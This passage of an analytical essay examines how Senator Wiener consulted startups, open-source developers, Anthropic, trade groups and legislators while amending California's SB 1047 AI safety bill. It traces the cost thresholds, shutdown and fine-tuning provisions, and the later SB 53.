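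Wiener later said that he had approached Y Combinator in 2023, but he didn't say whom he had contacted or whether anyone had answered, so the claim rests on his word. If it is true, a well-connected startup organisation had a chance to comment before the full bill existed.

The two sides certainly had some contact. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote on X that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect", and a month later the firm invited Wiener to discuss AI regulation at its San Francisco headquarters, according to GovTech's *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*

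### The hearing on 2 April

The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents for the bill's first hearing, all of them associations. Four were technology trade groups: TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the SIIA and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's manufacturers' association spoke for business more broadly. The other three represented advertisers, market researchers and businesses that want limits on lawsuits.

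The list of supporters was much longer, with 38 organisations besides the three sponsors. Many were AI safety groups, but the list also included AI startups such as Elicit and Imbue, and two investment firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. Some startups and investors therefore took part before the outcry, but all those on record supported the bill. None of the opponents spoke mainly for founders or open-source developers.

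The committee's staff quoted the objections at length. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models, and models built on them, over new competitors, though the group praised CalCompute. A coalition of associations said the bill would conflict with federal work on testing standards. They also complained that the bill's definition of a covered model included "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users".

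Wiener answered that the bill applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost "in excess of $100 million", and that most startups would have "zero new duties". Critics who doubted this were reading the bill correctly, because its definition of a covered model at that point set no minimum training cost and relied only on computing power or similar performance. As computing became cheaper and developers became more efficient, a small company might have trained such a model for far less than $100 million.

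### Startups and open-source developers join in

Y Combinator first took a public position on the bill in June, after the Senate had passed it, according to the political newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said its letter had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". More than 140 startups signed it, according to From the New World. The number and speed of the signatures suggest that founders cared about the bill once they learned of it, which fits the complaint that they had heard about it late.

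By then Wiener had held the town hall he promised in May. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the event, shows that he used it to announce changes, including a $100 million cost threshold and limits on the shutdown duty. He also said that advocacy groups had pressed him to require companies to get a licence before training the largest models, and that he had refused.

Andrew Ng, one of the bill's best-known critics, spoke directly to its author, Wiener. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Ng said that Wiener "didn’t say much during our call" and that the later changes did not address the concerns of many people in technology. Wiener told Goldman that he had accepted some of the industry's suggested amendments and disagreed with others. The two accounts are compatible, since Ng had access to Wiener but little influence over him.

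Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable. But he told Goldman that the bill didn't account for public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers, which might also train large models.

### The cost threshold

The $100 million threshold was in the bill by the Assembly's first hearing on 18 June. It addressed a common fear among founders that the bill would eventually cover them, and it replaced the vague test of similar performance. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz considered the threshold clear proof that the bill applied only to "a handful of big companies".

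Midha, of a16z, dismissed the threshold the next day, saying it had "the same fundamental flaws" as the limit on computing power because the bill would still regulate models and not their misuse. He also asked whether the $100 million would include researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs. The proposed text, which staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised for the hearing, already excluded salaries and data. It counted only computing power, priced at the average market rate when training began.

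Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument in its August letter to Wiener. It said that even young AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and that several in its portfolio had raised well over that amount to do so. It is hard to believe that startups in general routinely spent that much, but some well-funded ones could plausibly have reached the threshold. Wiener's repeated statement that the bill did not apply to startups was too broad, though true of nearly all of them.

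### Open models and fine-tuning

One of open-source developers' two main worries was the duty to be able to shut a model down, which a developer cannot do once other people have downloaded copies. Wiener said he had never meant the duty to cover those copies, and in June he amended the bill to make this clear.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the amendment had failed. The new definition of a shutdown covered copies and modified versions only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it did not apply that condition to the original model. The drafting was untidy, but the firm probably misread it, because the June text classed even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "derivative". The condition would therefore have applied to a copy on someone else's computer.

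The other worry was fine-tuning, which the trade associations had raised by the April hearing. In June, Wiener exempted companies whose fine-tuning used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic both wanted more protection, and in August he also exempted companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The associations had identified a real problem, and Wiener took four and a half months to fix it fully.

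The bill had included an advisory council on open-source AI from the start, and the June amendments also reserved one of the five seats on a new Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the advisers' guidelines could only add to the burdens on open models, since the bill's ordinary rules would apply to those models anyway.

### Changes that legislators wanted

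Some amendments made the bill stricter for industry. In June, the Assembly privacy committee added compulsory outside audits and removed an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model was safe enough. Staff said the changes would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. They also dismissed much of the criticism, calling the bill's requirements "not onerous".

The same staff recorded Wiener's promises to keep working with the committee on amendments covering enforcement, whistleblower protections, the structure of the new board, and moving CalCompute into the state's university system. The August rewrite included changes on all four. This weakens Chau's accusation that Wiener held back concessions to change the story around the bill, because Wiener had publicly committed to part of the package two months earlier.

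### What Anthropic asked for and got

Anthropic's requests are the best test of Wiener's willingness to listen, because the company put them in writing before the August rewrite and assessed the result afterwards. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed.

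Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that the state could punish a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It thought officials were likely to make mistakes if they set the rules this early. It proposed that companies write and publish their own safety protocols, and that the state act against those that lied about them. A developer would share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

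Calvin described the rewrite in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the amended bill with Anthropic's main requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | Did the August version include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over its most important duties, and the board stayed and grew from five members to nine |
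| Remove the references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop the requirement for public price lists | Yes |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, or less than 10 percent of the original model's cost if that is higher | Yes, but only the $10 million figure |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly: fines required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders earlier |
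| Narrow the whistleblower rules | Only slightly, by easing duties on contractors |
| Stop requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | No |

Critics other than Anthropic also benefited from the changes. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had both attacked the perjury penalty, and Andreessen Horowitz had also objected that the Frontier Model Division would have too much discretion. Calvin wrote that startups and larger companies had asked for the price lists to be removed.

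In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was "not certain of this". It still worried that ambiguous wording on audits could let officials interfere too early.

Anthropic also argued in the letter that rules on catastrophic risk should impose no unnecessary burdens, and that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process". This criticism is stronger evidence for the critics than most of what a16z said, because Anthropic had just judged the bill worth having. It suggests that Wiener's side did listen, but should have dealt with avoidable problems sooner.

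Wiener acknowledged that the amendments "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested", but he believed they met industry's core concerns, according to a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

### Those who stayed opposed

Many opponents did not change their minds. Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta warned that the bill would make California a less favourable place to develop AI, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill "premature" a week after the August changes. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) also wrote in opposition that month, stressing the need for uniform rules across the country and the world. No amendment to a state bill could have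 satisfied those who wanted federal rules.

Wiener had not heard of Representative Lofgren's concerns before her August letter, which implies that he hadn't asked for her views in the 11 months since he published SB 294. He had no duty to ask, because Congress has no part in passing state laws, and she could have written earlier. Still, her position on the House science committee made her an obvious person to consult.

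Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Wiener replied that the legislature handled such problems in separate bills and that about 30 AI bills were still under consideration.

Lofgren also warned that developers would have to build "kill switches" into their models, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model someone else could turn off. Wiener pointed out that the requirement did not apply to models outside the developer's possession, a change he had made in June. Lofgren's staff had either missed the change or found its wording unconvincing. Her concern was still valid for products that relied on a model running on its developer's computers.

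In a letter of 19 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress thanked Wiener and the Assembly for adding "flexibility and clarity" in the August rewrite, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### A different process in 2025

Governor Newsom, whose views mattered most, had not taken a public position while Wiener was revising the bill. Wiener told Goldman in July 2024 that he was in touch with Newsom's administration and "would love for the governor to provide feedback", but Newsom did not set out his objections until he vetoed the bill.

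After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics and industry experts. Wiener used recommendations from its 2025 report in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Experts chosen by the governor had set out principles before the legislature settled the main rules of SB 53, whereas in 2023 and 2024 Wiener had worked on a proposal with sponsors and then negotiated with its critics.

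The new bill also required less of developers. The working group favoured an approach it called "trust but verify", and SB 53 relied mainly on disclosure. For example, developers would have to say whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not have to maintain that ability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a large developer, to avoid burdening smaller startups. That addressed the problem Andreessen Horowitz had raised in 2024, since a startup can spend $100 million of its investors' money on training while earning very little.

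Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, crediting the working group and contrasting the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its support, after a lukewarm response to SB 1047 a year earlier, is some evidence that the new process worked better. But Anthropic had asked for fewer mandates in July 2024, and SB 53 gave it much of what it wanted, so the bill's contents may explain its support just as well as the consultation does.

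The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is weaker evidence. Senators voted before the Assembly committee made its changes, and they had passed SB 1047 almost as easily, by 32–1, when they first voted on it.
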